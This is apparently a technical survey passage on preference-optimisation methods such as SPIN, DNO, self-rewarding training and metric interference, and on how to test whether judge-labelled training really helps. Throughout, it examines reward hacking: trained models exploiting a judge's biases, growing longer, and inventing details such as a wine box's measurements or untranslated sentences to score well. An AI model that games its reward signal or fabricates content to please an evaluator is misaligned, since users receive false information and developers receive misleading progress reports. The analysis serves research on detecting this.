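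Tracking how often the judge agrees with people requires two fixed samples. The first is about 200 pairs that people have already compared, which the judge scores again each round. Any change in agreement on these pairs comes from the judge, for example because a provider has updated the model behind it. The second is a fixed set of prompts that the current model answers anew each round, so people have to compare the new answers with the demonstrations each time. If agreement falls on the second sample but not the first, the model's writing has probably changed in a way the judge handles badly. *RSPO*, a method for keeping self-play close to a trusted reference model, addresses the same danger, that a model learns to exploit flaws in the feedback instead of becoming more helpful.

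With 200 pairs, a fall in agreement from 80% to 75% could easily be due to chance, while a fall to 70% probably isn't. After a clear fall, the developer should stop reversing pairs and measure the judge's error rates again before the next round.

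## When the procedure becomes self-rewarding training

When a developer reverses pairs in every round, most demonstrations are at first answers to imitate. As the model wins more often, more of them become answers to avoid, and the model's own samples replace them as the target. The procedure then begins to resemble self-rewarding training, in which a model learns from pairs of its own answers that it has labelled itself. How close the resemblance is depends on who writes the candidate answers and who decides which one is better.

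### Who writes the answers and who judges them

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had one model both write the answers and judge them. In online DPO, the model writes both answers, but an outside judge such as a reward model labels them. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO), compared a model's answers with each other and with an answer by a stronger model, which was also the judge.

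| Method | Source of the two answers | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Demonstration and current model | A fixed rule that the demonstration wins |
| fDPO | An existing preference pair | The dataset's own label (a reward model decides only whether the pair stays) |
| DNPO, after its first round | Demonstration and current model | GPT-4o-mini |
| CPO | Human reference, GPT-4 and the model in training | Two translation metrics |
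| DNO | Current model and a stronger model | The stronger model |
| Online DPO with a reward model | Current model | The reward model |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | Current model | Current model |

Only the last row is self-rewarding in the strict sense. If a developer removed the demonstrations from DNPO and compared two model samples instead, GPT-4o-mini would still be the judge, so the result would be training on AI feedback. An outside judge stays the same while the model changes, so people can measure its errors and allow for them. When a model judges itself, the judge changes after every round, so earlier measurements of its errors may no longer apply.

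A method's name isn't enough to place it in this table. The open-source library verl, which trains language models with reinforcement learning, includes a version of SPIN. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a function picks a better and a worse one, and the model trains on that pair with the DPO loss, so neither answer is a demonstration. The example uses GSM8K's school mathematics problems and ranks the answers with a rule. GSM8K's written solutions are probably used only as an answer key, since a rule needs the correct number to check against.

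The documentation fairly describes this as the changing target that the SPIN paper suggested for getting past the limit set by human demonstrations. But a developer who chose the recipe to imitate demonstrations would instead get online DPO with a task metric as the judge. This isn't self-rewarding training either, because the model doesn't grade its own work.

### Reversal as the win share rises

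Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs and reverses every pair in which the model's answer is judged better than the demonstration. The win shares below are illustrative. The net push is the number of pairs that make a demonstration more likely minus the number that make one less likely. It is calculated at the first step of an iteration, when all pairs have equal weight.

| Judged model wins | Demonstration chosen | Demonstration rejected | Net push |
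|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 700 | 300 | +400 |
| 60% | 400 | 600 | −200 |
| 95% | 50 | 950 | −900 |

When the judge prefers the model's answer in 30% of pairs, the demonstrations are still the main training target. At 60%, they are the target only some of the time, and training makes them less likely overall. At 95%, they are nearly always the rejected answer, and the procedure is almost SPIN with the labels swapped. The judge then contributes very little, because a rule that always preferred the model's answer would give the same label in 950 of the 1,000 pairs.

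The model's own samples also teach it less than one might expect. Take the extreme case in which the developer reverses every pair. The chosen answers are then ordinary samples from the current model $\pi_k$, and their average contribution to the first step is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_k}\big[\nabla\log\pi_k(y'|x)\big]=\sum_{y'}\nabla\pi_k(y'|x)=\nabla 1=0$$

Training raises the probability of each answer as often as the model already writes it. Since probabilities add up to one, these increases cancel on average, leaving only the push away from the demonstrations. With one sample per prompt the cancellation is imperfect, so the model also drifts a little towards the answers it happened to sample. By the same argument, plain SPIN's first step is on average a supervised step towards the demonstrations, which fits Pan and colleagues' finding that SPIN and supervised training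 are nearly equivalent.

Reversal at 95% is therefore not self-rewarding training, even if the model is its own judge, because no pair compares two of the model's answers. It teaches the model to differ from the demonstrations but little about which of its own answers are better. A developer who reaches this point can draw several samples and use the best one as the chosen answer. The chosen answers are then better than the model's average, and the training updates toward them no longer cancel out.

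### Direct Nash Optimization

DNO shows the same shift in real training runs, with a stronger model's answers in the place of demonstrations. In its theory, the reward of an answer $y$ is its chance of beating a fresh answer from the current model:

$$r_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[P(y\succ y'\,|\,x)\big]$$

An answer that beats 90% of the model's samples has a reward of 0.9, whoever wrote it. If the model improves until the same answer beats only 10% of its samples, the reward falls to 0.1. Repeated exact updates towards higher reward lead, on average, to a Nash equilibrium, which here means a model that no other model beats more than half the time.

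The practical version approximates this with DPO. In each round:

1. The model in training, the student, writes five answers to every prompt.
2. GPT-4-Turbo, the teacher, scores them side by side with an answer of its own, on a six-point scale.
3. Answers that score 5 or 6 can be chosen. The rejected answer must score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the student wrote the chosen one.
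4. The student trains on these pairs, plus a smaller share of pairs from earlier rounds.

Rosset and colleagues began with Orca-2.5, a 7B model, and ran three rounds, each on a different third of UltraFeedback's prompts. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, repeated the method with two other students and GPT-4o as the teacher. Both papers report the number of pairs of each kind. The table uses those counts to show how often the student's answer was chosen in pairs with one answer from the student and one from the teacher.

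| Student | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-2.5 7B | 12% | 49% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 9% | 47% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 5% | 21% | 29% |

For Orca-2.5, the teacher's answer went from the usual target to the usual negative example in three rounds, but the rule for building pairs exaggerates the change. In the last round, an average of 1.9 of the five student answers beat the teacher's, a judged win share of 38%. The rule required a one-point lead to keep a student win and a two-point lead to keep a teacher win, so it kept most of the student's wins and few of the teacher's. A developer who sets unequal margins should therefore track both the judged win share and the share of chosen answers that the model wrote.

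Both papers also compare DNO with a SPIN-style rule that always prefers the teacher, and with a restricted version that trains only on pairs the teacher won. When the model's answer beats the teacher's, DNO roughly corresponds to reversing the pair, the SPIN-style rule to keeping it, and the restricted version to dropping it. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, against GPT-4-Turbo for Orca-2.5 and GPT-4o for Llama.

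| Rule | Orca-2.5, length-adjusted | Orca-2.5, raw | Llama, length-adjusted | Llama, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher always chosen | 16.18 | 16.13 | 35.17 | 41.99 |
| Only the teacher's wins | 21.61 | 19.21 | 37.98 | 38.62 |
| Full DNO | 22.59 | 24.97 | 43.90 | 41.77 |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that a student has to learn from pairs in which it beats its teacher. Their results support this only weakly. The full method leads the restricted one by 5.8 points in raw win rate but by only 1.0 after adjustment for length, so longer answers may account for most of the difference. For Llama, the adjusted lead is 5.9 points, but the SPIN-style rule is level with full DNO in raw win rate. The full method also adds pairs of two student answers, which plain reversal lacks. The clearer result is that always preferring the teacher gave the lowest adjusted score in both papers.

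### Where dropping leads

Dropping pairs can't turn into self-rewarding training, because every remaining pair still has a human demonstration as its chosen answer. Instead, the training data runs out. In the illustrative example, dropping the pairs where the judge prefers the model's answer leaves 700 pairs, then 400, then 50.

Those last 50 pairs may be the worst of the original set. Suppose the judge is right 96% of the time in both directions and reports 95% model wins. The true share is then almost 99%, and about 40 of the 50 surviving pairs are model wins that the judge missed, so their labels are false. The exact figure depends on the judge's error rates, but when the demonstration rarely wins, many of its apparent wins can be judge errors. The developer should have people check the surviving pairs before training on them.

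Morimura and colleagues argue that filtering relies less on the reward model than online DPO does. This holds for fDPO, which never trains on the new answer. In a SPIN-style pair, the generated answer is the rejected one, so training uses it, but never as a target. The judge still influences the model by selecting which demonstrations to keep. If it consistently rejects short, plain ones, the model learns from the long ones. But under filtering, the judge can't make an answer with an invented blouse the target, a mistake that reversal allows.

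### How Self-Rewarding Language Models work

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and on 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. They then repeated the following steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer from 0 to 5, three times, and the grades are averaged.
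4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades form a pair, unless the grades are equal.
5. DPO training on these pairs produces the next model.

| Model | New pairs | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Wins and losses against the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | – | 9.94% | – |
| After one round of DPO | 3,964 | 15.38% | 55.5% and 11.7% |
| After two rounds of DPO | 6,942 | 20.44% | 47.7% and 12.5% |

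The gains are large, and human demonstrations contributed only the starting point. But the model didn't improve in mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues infer that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better, and they expect the effect to saturate.

Self-rewarding training also relies more on outside judgment than its name implies, so a model that grades itself can still carry over the preferences of the people or models that taught it to grade. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 to compare checkpoints and decide when to stop training. The fine-tuned model generated the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. Later projects used stronger models for this step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, selected grading examples with GPT-4o, and *Self-Consistency of the Internal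 Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to prepare them for its self-judging baseline.

Developers should be careful about reusing the original grading prompt on demonstrations. It awards the fourth of its five points to an answer "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". This makes little difference when the model wrote both answers, but a human demonstration could lose the point simply because a person wrote it.

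### Saturation and errors that reinforce themselves

When one model writes both answers, they can become too alike to learn from. Wang and colleagues ran four rounds of self-rewarding training on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs. The gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size. They prove that the part of the DPO gradient that tells the model which way to move is bounded by

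$$\lVert\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\rVert\le C\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers and $C$ depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the gradient shrinks towards zero.

Their remedy uses the initial model's worst sample as the rejected answer if it scores lower than the current model's worst. It also trains a temporary next version of the model and uses that version's best answer as the chosen one if it scores higher than the current model's best. With about the same amount of computing, this raised Llama's AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 29.44%, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding training. A weak demonstration could serve the same purpose as the initial model's answer, because it stays fixed while the model improves. This is probably the best use for demonstrations that the model nearly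 always beats, if the chosen answer is the best of several samples.

Keeping the answers apart doesn't help if the verdicts are wrong, though. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified form of self-rewarding training in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model. If training fits this reward exactly and $\beta=1$, each new probability is proportional to the square of the old one, so training amplifies whatever the model already considers likely. A model that starts by giving a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% would give the wrong answer 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two, and 96% after three. If the right answer had started at 60%, it would have reached 96% instead.

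This kind of judge would be useless on SPIN-style pairs. In the earlier example, the demonstration had a log-probability of −40 and the model sample −30, so the sample would win by ten points whatever it contained. A prompted model's grades can at least differ from its likelihoods, but small models grade poorly. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B grade its own answers to about 60,000 prompts, and roughly 80% of the answers received a 4 out of 5. If grades were independent, at least 64% of pairs would be ties.

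Researchers have tried several ways to improve the judge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a mathematical solution, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. It also describes a variant in which the model evaluates its own judgements. These changes may make the judgements more accurate, but the same model still writes and grades the answers, so an error that affects both may remain.

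An outside judge avoids this loop, but its errors can still accumulate. Rosset and colleagues warn that a labeling mistake carries over into later rounds and can only be fixed by going back to the round that introduced it. In their DNO run, the average student answer grew from 162 words to 671 after the first round, then fell to 361. They interpret the jump as training wasted on a spurious signal.

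Drawing more samples doesn't necessarily help either. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had a reward model pick the best and worst of up to 200 answers per prompt. Going beyond five samples didn't steadily improve the trained model and sometimes made it worse. They got better results when the rejected answer scored about two standard deviations below the prompt's average than when it was the worst one.

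### Is the demonstration just another candidate?

One view is that a demonstration has no special status once a judge labels every pair. The loss receives two texts and their order, with no record of who wrote them. If the judge prefers a fluent invention to an honest demonstration, training favors the invention, even though a human wrote the demonstration. Several translation projects left out the human references and still improved their models. Comparing two samples from the model is also more useful in one respect, because it teaches the model to choose between answers it might actually give.

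The opposing view is that demonstrations can supply answers the model almost never writes itself. Suppose the model answers a specialist question correctly once in 1,000 attempts. Five samples will include a correct answer only 0.5% of the time, so the judge will rarely have one to select, while an expert's demonstration supplies it every time. The original self-rewarding experiments showed no progress in mathematics, which fits this argument, although the prompts may simply have contained little mathematics.

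A demonstration can also give the judge a reference point. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea with Qwen-2.5-7B in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*. The model reads a document, writes a question and a reference answer based on it, and then answers the question several times without the document. It can see the document and reference answer again when it writes the grading criteria, so the judge has information that the model lacked when answering.

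The gains were modest but fairly consistent. For the instruction-tuned model, the creative writing score rose from 59.8 to 62.6, and the win rate on ArenaHard, a test of general requests, rose from 50.1% to 53.8%. A demonstration could help the judge as the document does, but only if the judge sees it while grading the model's answer. In DNPO, GPT-4o-mini scores the two answers separately, so the demonstration doesn't help it grade the model's answer.

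Fixed texts also help reveal when a judge's standards change. In both DNO studies, the teacher's average score fell over the three rounds, although its answers never changed. It fell from 4.99 to 4.59 in Rosset and colleagues' study and from 4.86 to 4.26 in Tsai and colleagues' Llama run. Each round used different prompts, so harder prompts could be the cause. Rescoring the fixed sample of pairs described earlier would rule out that explanation.

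The two views are mostly right about different pairs. A demonstration that loses to the model's answer is a negative example that another weak answer could replace, while one that beats everything the model writes adds something that a second sample can't. A developer can estimate how often demonstrations win, without training a model, by scoring each one against five of the model's answers. If demonstrations were no different from those answers, they would rank first among the six about 17% of the time, ignoring ties. A much higher figure for medical questions, for example, would be a good reason to keep the medical demonstrations, as long as people confirm that the judge is right about them.

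### The replacement test

A direct test is to replace the demonstrations with second samples from the model and see whether the trained model changes. In the closest published experiment, Tsai and colleagues removed GPT-4o's answers from DNO and trained Llama only on pairs of its own answers. Llama's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o fell from 43.90% to 36.97%, but was still 5.3 points above the untrained model's. Its raw win rate fell only from 41.77% to 40.91%.

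The result is hard to interpret. The model trained with GPT-4o's answers wrote answers twice as long on average, so the apparent loss depends on the length adjustment. GPT-4o was also the evaluator and may favour a model that has learned to write like it. About half of the pairs in the full run contained one of GPT-4o's answers, so removing them probably meant less training. Each result also comes from a single run. Another run with GPT-4o's answers and the same margin, but different scripts and a limit on training steps, scored only 37.72%.

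A developer with SPIN-style pairs can run a cleaner version:

1. Start every run from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts, judge and training settings.
2. In run A, pair one model sample with the demonstration. In run B, pair the same sample with a second one from the same model.
3. In both runs, make the higher-scoring answer the chosen one and leave out ties. Train on equal numbers of pairs.
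4. Add run C, in which the second answer is whichever of eight further samples scores closest to the demonstration.
5. Compare the trained models using people or a judge from another model family.

Run C is included because the size of the score gap can itself affect the results. If scores follow a normal distribution, two random samples differ by only 1.13 standard deviations on average. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs about one standard deviation apart, with both responses from the upper end of the range, its length-adjusted win rate was 34.63%, compared with 48.18% for pairs four standard deviations apart. Run B could therefore do worse than run A merely because its pairs are closer in score.

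If all three runs give similar results, the demonstrations are interchangeable with the model's own samples. The method is then training on AI feedback, or self-rewarding training if the model is the judge, and the developer can add prompts that have no demonstrations. If A beats B but not C, the demonstrations helped only by widening the gap. If A also beats C, they contribute something the judge's score doesn't capture. If A does worse than both, the demonstrations are hurting the model's performance.

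For some prompts, none of the eight samples will score close to the demonstration. The developer should leave these prompts out of all three runs and count them separately, because their demonstrations are the hardest to replace. The result applies only to the round tested, because demonstrations that matter when the model wins 30% of pairs may be replaceable when it wins 60%.

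## Testing whether the correction helped

A judge that chose the training labels will tend to score the trained model highly, whether or not people prefer its answers. The judge's scores reflect an answer's quality and the judge's own biases, such as a preference for headings. If the developer uses those scores to pick the chosen answers, they will differ from the rejected ones in both ways, and training can teach the model to match the judge's biases as well as to write better answers.

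Suppose, with made-up numbers, that quality accounts for 60% of the variance in a judge's score gaps and unrelated bias accounts for the other 40%. If both are normally distributed, then when a chosen answer leads by ten points, six of those points come from quality on average. A model that learned both equally well would gain ten points from this judge but only six from an unbiased one. The model may learn the bias faster, because headings are easier to copy than sound reasoning. Finding no gain with this judge is more informative than finding one, because it means training failed even by the standard that set the labels.

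### Metric interference in translation

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference, which occurs when developers use the same metric, or related ones, both to tune a system and to evaluate it. Interference is direct if developers use the metric to select the system's output at test time. It is indirect if the metric influences the model's weights through the training data or objective, as when a developer uses it to drop or reverse pairs. Pombal and colleagues expect direct interference to distort evaluation more.

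To study the indirect kind, they trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on separate sets of 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. One set was a random sample, and each of the others contained the examples that one reference-free metric scored highest. The table shows the results for English-to-Chinese translation.

| Examples selected by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | BLEU |
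|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 21.70 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.16 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 24.16 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 23.07 |

On each of the three metrics, the model trained on that metric's own selection scored best, so these scores can't show which filter is best. But every filtered model scored higher than the random one on all three metrics and on BLEU, so filtering probably did help. In the other three translation directions, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection scored best on all three metrics, so the pattern isn't universal.

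For direct interference, the translation model Tower-v2-7B generated 20 translations of each sentence. A metric scored each translation using the others as references, and the translation with the best average score became the output. The results below are also for English to Chinese.

| How the system picked its output | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 44.46 |
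| COMET picked | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT picked | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 39.14 |

Selecting with COMET clearly raises COMET scores but slightly lowers BLEURT scores, and selecting with BLEURT does the opposite. A gain of more than one COMET point normally means that people prefer the new system over 90% of the time. Yet in the 2024 WMT competition, a Tower system that used COMET for selection ranked first in every language pair on automatic metrics but not in human evaluation.

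Checking with one other metric may not reveal the problem. CometKiwi scores rose whichever metric was used to pick the translations, and in the other three directions, COMET and BLEURT scores each rose when the other metric was used. Scores from language-model judges can also rise together. When Prometheus 2, a 7B judge, picked the Chinese-to-English translations, its own average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06. The score from InstructScore, another language-model judge, also rose, from −6.07 to −5.99, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78. COMET could be the one that is wrong, but a developer who checked only the two language models would not have seen the conflict.

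Average scores also don't show where the metrics disagree. When Pombal and colleagues replaced the 7B Tower model with a 70B one, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they used COMET to choose the output instead, agreement fell to about 63%, and for roughly a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. They found a similar distortion between COMET and human scores.

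### A correction for the interfering metric

As a remedy, Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, which estimates the score that the interfering metric would have given without interference. They train a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on translations that COMET didn't influence, so that it learns to predict COMET's scores from those of other metrics. The forest's predictions then replace COMET's real scores for the affected system, and the method needs no human ratings.

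The test of MintAdjust used human-rated WMT translations in 11 language pairs and measured soft pairwise accuracy, which is 1 if a metric ranks every pair of systems as people do and with the same confidence. MintAdjust barely changed the overall score, from 0.8277 for unadjusted COMET to 0.8278, but it raised the score for comparisons with the strongest systems from 0.6775 to 0.6846. Replacing COMET with another single metric lowered the overall score, to 0.8219 with MetricX and 0.8199 with xCOMET.

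A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems did much better, scoring 0.8656, but Pombal and colleagues found this setting by comparing many on the same test data, so the figure is probably optimistic. Reference-based metrics are also poorly suited to relabelling, because the demonstration would be the reference.

MintAdjust has other limits. The metrics it learns from may share the interfering metric's biases, and the tests covered only direct interference by COMET. Pombal and colleagues leave preference optimisation for future work, and they did not test the set of chat judges that a chat model's developer would need in place of the translation metrics.

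### How independent the published evaluations were

The main studies of relabelling and filtering differ a good deal in how far their evaluations depend on the labelling judge.

| | DNPO | CPO | fDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What labelled or filtered the pairs | GPT-4o-mini | KIWI-XXL and XCOMET | A reward model trained on the gold model's labels |
| Main evaluation | GPT-4o-mini and six benchmarks | KIWI-XXL, XCOMET and the related KIWI-22 | Gold reward model |
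| Additional automatic checks | Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o | BLEURT, COMET-22 and BLEU | GPT-4o |
| Human check | None | 400 pairs of translations | Two annotators, 100 prompts |
| Runs per setting | One reported | One reported | Three to five |

The abstract of the DNPO paper reports a 29.4% gap between wins and losses "in GPT-4 evaluations". This matches iteration 3, in which GPT-4o-mini preferred DNPO's answer 57.51% of the time and SPIN's 28.07%, so the figure comes from the same judge that chose the labels. The gap was smaller in the two earlier iterations, at 24.7 points in iteration 1 and 19.4 in iteration 2. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the more useful of the two because it comes from a different developer than GPT-4o-mini.

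All these comparisons test the complete method, including its noise, against SPIN. Only the benchmarks test relabelling alone, and its gains there were small. The benchmarks have answer keys, so a judge's bias can't inflate the scores. But five of the six are multiple-choice tests, which show little about the quality of a chat answer.

Xu and colleagues asked whether CPO's translations were better or merely suited the metrics. Part of their answer is that supervised fine-tuning and DPO, trained on the same metric-selected data, sometimes lowered scores on those metrics. If those methods couldn't benefit from the metrics' biases, they argue, CPO's gains are unlikely to come from bias alone. This argument is weak because a method that fails to learn from its labels won't learn their biases either, and CPO did learn from its labels. Pombal and colleagues also cite work by Gisserot-Boukhlef and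 colleagues (2024), who found signs of metric interference in models trained with CPO.

The BLEURT results are better evidence. Pombal and colleagues report that BLEURT has a correlation of 0.75 with COMET, but only 0.47 with CometKiwi and 0.36 with the reference-free version of xCOMET, which are smaller relatives of the metrics used to label CPO's pairs. For translation into English, CPO raised the average BLEURT score from 73.96 to 74.79. The gain was 2.11 points for Chinese, but only 0.21 to 0.42 for German, Czech and Russian.

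Chinese to English is also the only direction that people rated. Their preference for the CPO model is too large to be chance, so the improvement there is probably real. The BLEURT scores suggest that it may be much smaller in other languages. The ratings also don't show that relabelling caused the gain, because Xu and colleagues ran no version that always preferred the human reference.

fDPO has the most convincing evaluation of the three. The gold model's scores aren't independent, but GPT-4o and the two annotators played no part in labelling or filtering, and both favoured fDPO. This applies only to the Anthropic HH experiments. On AlpacaFarm, Morimura and colleagues relied on the gold model alone, so their findings about margins and reward-model size rest on weaker evidence.

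### The comparison that would isolate the effect

To find out whether relabelling itself helps, a developer needs at least four runs that start from the same checkpoint and use the same samples and the same judge's verdicts. One run keeps the pairs in which the judge preferred the model's answer, one drops them, and one reverses them. The fourth, random drop, removes pairs at random, matching the number the drop run removed for each type of prompt.

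The gap between drop and random drop shows whether the judge picked the right pairs to remove. The gap between random drop and keep shows the effect of having less data and a different mix of prompts. The DNPO experiments did not include random reversal, which would be the matching control for the reverse run.

All runs should have the same number of training steps. Suppose there are 20,000 pairs, the judge prefers the model's answer in 30% of them, and each step uses 64 pairs. One pass takes 313 steps with all the pairs but only 219 after dropping, so the drop runs need about 1.43 passes to reach 313 steps. The random-drop run repeats its pairs just as often, which separates the effect of repetition from that of filtering.

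Models trained for the same number of steps may not move equally far from their starting points. False labels partly cancel correct ones, so a model that keeps them may change less. Morimura and colleagues plotted reward against the number of steps and against KL divergence, which measures how far a model has moved from its initial version. If reversing pairs gives a higher reward after the same number of steps but not at the same divergence, a higher learning rate might produce the same gain in the model that keeps the false labels.

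Each run also needs several random seeds. On the helpfulness data with 25% original answers, the average win rate of the three DPO runs had a standard error of 1.5 points. That implies that individual runs vary by about 2.6 points around their average. If every method varied as much, a gap of less than about 6 points could be chance with three runs each, and less than about 4 with five. (An estimate of the spread from only three runs is itself rough.)

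The final comparison should use prompts that weren't used in training, a judge that didn't label the pairs, and people who don't know which model wrote which answer. If people prefer one model's answers 55% of the time, detecting that preference with 80% probability takes about 800 independent comparisons. It's better to compare the model trained with dropped pairs directly with the one trained with reversed pairs than to compare each with the starting model, because a small difference between two large gains is easy to miss.

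Yang and colleagues tested keeping and reversing pairs, and Morimura and colleagues tested keeping and dropping them. Neither study tested random dropping, and the fDPO runs took fewer steps than the DPO runs despite having up to twice as many epochs. Yeh and Li compared dropping, reversing and leaving the data uncleaned, but on existing preference pairs. The DNO studies are closer to SPIN's setup and use rules that roughly match keeping, dropping and reversing, but they use a stronger model's answers instead of human demonstrations. In the Llama runs, GPT-4o both labelled the pairs and evaluated the results.

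### How failure shows after training

**The judge's scores rise but human preference doesn't.** In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) met a similar failure in subtitle translation. They trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations to those of Qwen2.5-7B, so the labels depended on each translation's origin, as in SPIN. The reward model was right 99.5% of the time. They then used it to train the Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily, but the scores GPT-4o gave the translations didn't improve as steadily, and the trained model did worse than one fine-tuned with supervision on the same source texts. Some of its translations contained sentences with no counterpart in the source.

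GPT-4o isn't a neutral evaluator here, because it wrote the preferred translations. Reinforcement learning exploits a reward model more directly than relabelling does, but the same check applies to both. People should compare answers from several checkpoints without knowing their source, and the developer should plot their preferences next to the judge's scores. Testing only the final model can't show when the preferences and scores began to diverge.

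**Answers get longer.** Average length before and after training is the obvious thing to check, but longer answers can also be better. To separate the two, the developer can fit the chance that model A beats model B as

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma\left(a+b\log\frac{L_A}{L_B}\right)$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the two answers. At equal length, A's win rate is $\sigma(a)$. If A wins 60% of all comparisons but $a=0.04$, its win rate at equal length is only 51%, so length explains nearly all of its lead. Normal lengths don't rule out other kinds of exploitation, since Li and colleagues saw no significant abnormality in length when their model was inventing text. A cap on length can limit this problem in an experiment. Morimura and colleagues allowed at most 64 tokens per answer on AlpacaFarm, but 256 on Anthropic HH, where longer answers could have played a larger part.

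**Honest refusals turn into invented detail.** For example, the DNPO model made up measurements for a wine box. Yang and colleagues used a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, which can't detect this because the model only chooses between supplied answers. Their large TruthfulQA gain is therefore compatible with a model that invents more when it writes freely. A better check is a fixed set of prompts that ask for information the model doesn't have, such as the size of a box that the prompt never describes. People count how often each model states that the information is missing and how often it makes something up. The set also needs matching prompts that do contain the information, or a model that always refused would get a perfect score.

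The developer should have a judge from another model family score the same answers. If scores improve only under the labelling judge, its biases are a likely explanation, though the second judge could also be less sensitive to a real difference. People can settle this by reading a random sample of the answers on which the judges disagree. The results for Prometheus and InstructScore show that agreement between judges needs checking too, so people should also read some of the answers that both judges score as improved.
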